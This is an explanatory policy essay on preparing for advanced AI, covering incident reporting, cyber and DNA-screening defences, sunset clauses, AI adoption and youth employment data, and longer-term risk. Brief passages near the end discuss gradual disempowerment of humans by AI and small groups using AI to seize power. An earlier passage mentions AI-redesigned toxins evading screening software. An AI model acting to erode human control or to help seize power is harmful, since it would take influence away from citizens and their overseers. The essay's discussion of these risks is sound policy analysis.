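A reporting law has to define what counts as an incident, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what will cause one. Reporting is valuable because it warns others who face the same danger. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood the altitude they were cleared to fly at. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that collects reports of such near misses from the whole industry.

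AI has no equally established system. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important gaps, and that regulators should interpret it broadly so that companies must report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that a May 2026 incident involving the software distribution service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal came to light only later. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed meetings where participants were still working out which institutions serious incidents would require.

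### Defences against cyber and biological attack

To defend against cyberattacks, an organisation needs to know what software it runs and where the faults are. Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by earlier tools that search programs for faults automatically. These tools have found faults better than unaided human experts for years, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers because they had more money and better access to their own systems. Google's OSS-Fuzz service for open-source software had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 2023.

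Large technology companies benefit most from such tools. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies often have nobody to run them, so Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for this work. They also admit that the early internet had a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. A similar period with AI could do more damage, because hospitals and power grids now depend far more on computers.

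Biological defences can focus on the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker still needs after obtaining instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, but only if their software can recognise them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs detected about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening programs therefore need regular updates as AI improves, and attackers could still order from companies that do not screen.

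### Public expertise and expiry dates

Skilled officials are useful in many possible futures because a government can move them from one problem to another. *Radical Optionality* argues for hiring them early because AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, and governments will have to oversee it in some way. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also think some preparation is justified despite the uncertainty. The research organisation RAND adds that accidents, misuse and disruption reduce a country's net gain from AI, an argument that may persuade competitive governments.

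The contribution of expertise is hard to measure because a reform may bring in better-paid inspectors and better equipment at the same time, as the American steamboat law of 1852 did. Expert bodies are also easy to cut. Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on science, and closed it in 1995 to save around $20 million a year.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause only requires the law to be re-examined. Legislators must choose the date, but they don't have to predict what they will have learned by then. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Another expiry date forced a vote in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden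 had revealed two years earlier. The deadline made a difference in that case because new evidence had arrived. For AI, even a two-year interval might be too long if models keep improving at their recent pace.

Most of these measures need less foresight than a compute threshold but more cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect them because of this need for cooperation. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, whereas protecting hospitals requires legislation, money and work by many separate agencies. The American government has accumulated so many procedures and veto points that it struggles to coordinate such work. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair the normal process than bypass it, but the repair might take too long for the preparations to be made in time.

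### Whether there is enough time

The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau survey question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) discuss these surveys. Over those eight months, the odds that a firm uses AI grew at an annual rate of about 46 per cent. At that rate, half of firms would use AI in a little over three years and 90 per cent in about nine. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent would take almost twelve years, compared with 2.2 years in Chen's model.

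This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but a count of firms is a poor measure of how extensively each firm uses AI. A company that drafts one advertisement with AI counts the same as one that automates half its office. Growth could also speed up if agents become reliable enough for firms to use them with little reorganisation.

Employment data are more worrying for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap was 13 per cent in the Stanford researchers' first study, a year earlier.

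Economists dispute how much of this AI has caused. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022, and many of the exposed jobs are in software. The first Stanford study accounted for this partly by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of company-wide problems but not of changes that affect only programmers, such as a correction after too much hiring. The growing gap fits the AI explanation better than it fits a single shock that should have faded by now, but it does not settle the question.

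A government can prepare for AI's effects on work without settling how fast they will arrive. If firms are hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, support for displaced workers will miss the people affected, because a graduate who never found a first job has no lost wage to replace. American unemployment insurance, for example, generally requires recent earnings. Slow change can also hurt for a long time. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, wages lagged behind output for sixty years, according to Allen's figures.

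### Gradual disempowerment

All these preparations assume that governments and other institutions will keep serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) questions this assumption, arguing that AI could erode human influence over society step by step, even without a hostile system or a sudden leap in capability. States look after citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and fighting, and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

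Suppose workers pay 70 per cent of a government's taxes, and a general strike stops most of that revenue. If AI reduces their share to 10 per cent, the same strike hardly affects the budget. Income support would keep these people fed, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. They could also lose influence over politics and culture, because companies that rely less on workers and customers would have more money to influence both.

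*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism has some force, because AI needs power stations, chip factories and peaceful trade, and millions of people without an income could disrupt all of them. But disruption is a poor safeguard, since it would hurt the same people, and a state with automated police might suppress it.

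A better reply is that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that produced them if people have secured their rights beforehand. Many governments of oil-rich countries live on oil revenue and give citizens little say, but Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that adaptation alone is not enough. They want societies to strengthen people's influence and also limit the growth of AI's, which would require regulation and international coordination.

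### Preparations that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue against waiting to prepare until AI's effects are clear. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have passed in about 31 hours. They accept that many problems could be left to more capable AI advisers later, but argue that some decisions would come before those advisers were ready and that some institutions take years to build.

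Some agreements also become harder to reach once people know who will benefit. Two countries that might each lead in AI have reason to promise to share the gains, but once one is far ahead, it has little reason to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry in particular about small groups using AI to seize power, who may claim resources in space, and how to treat AI systems that might have interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that rules written so early will probably be wrong. Britain's first Factory Act, for example, protected apprentices just as mill-owners stopped using them. Whether to wait depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Suppose an agreement signed now would be worth 50 because its terms are crude, and a better-informed one in five years would be worth 90. Waiting is better only if the parties are more than 56 per cent likely to still be willing to sign. A college loses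 little by postponing a retraining course until employers know which skills they need, but a promise to share power has to be made before anyone knows who will hold it.
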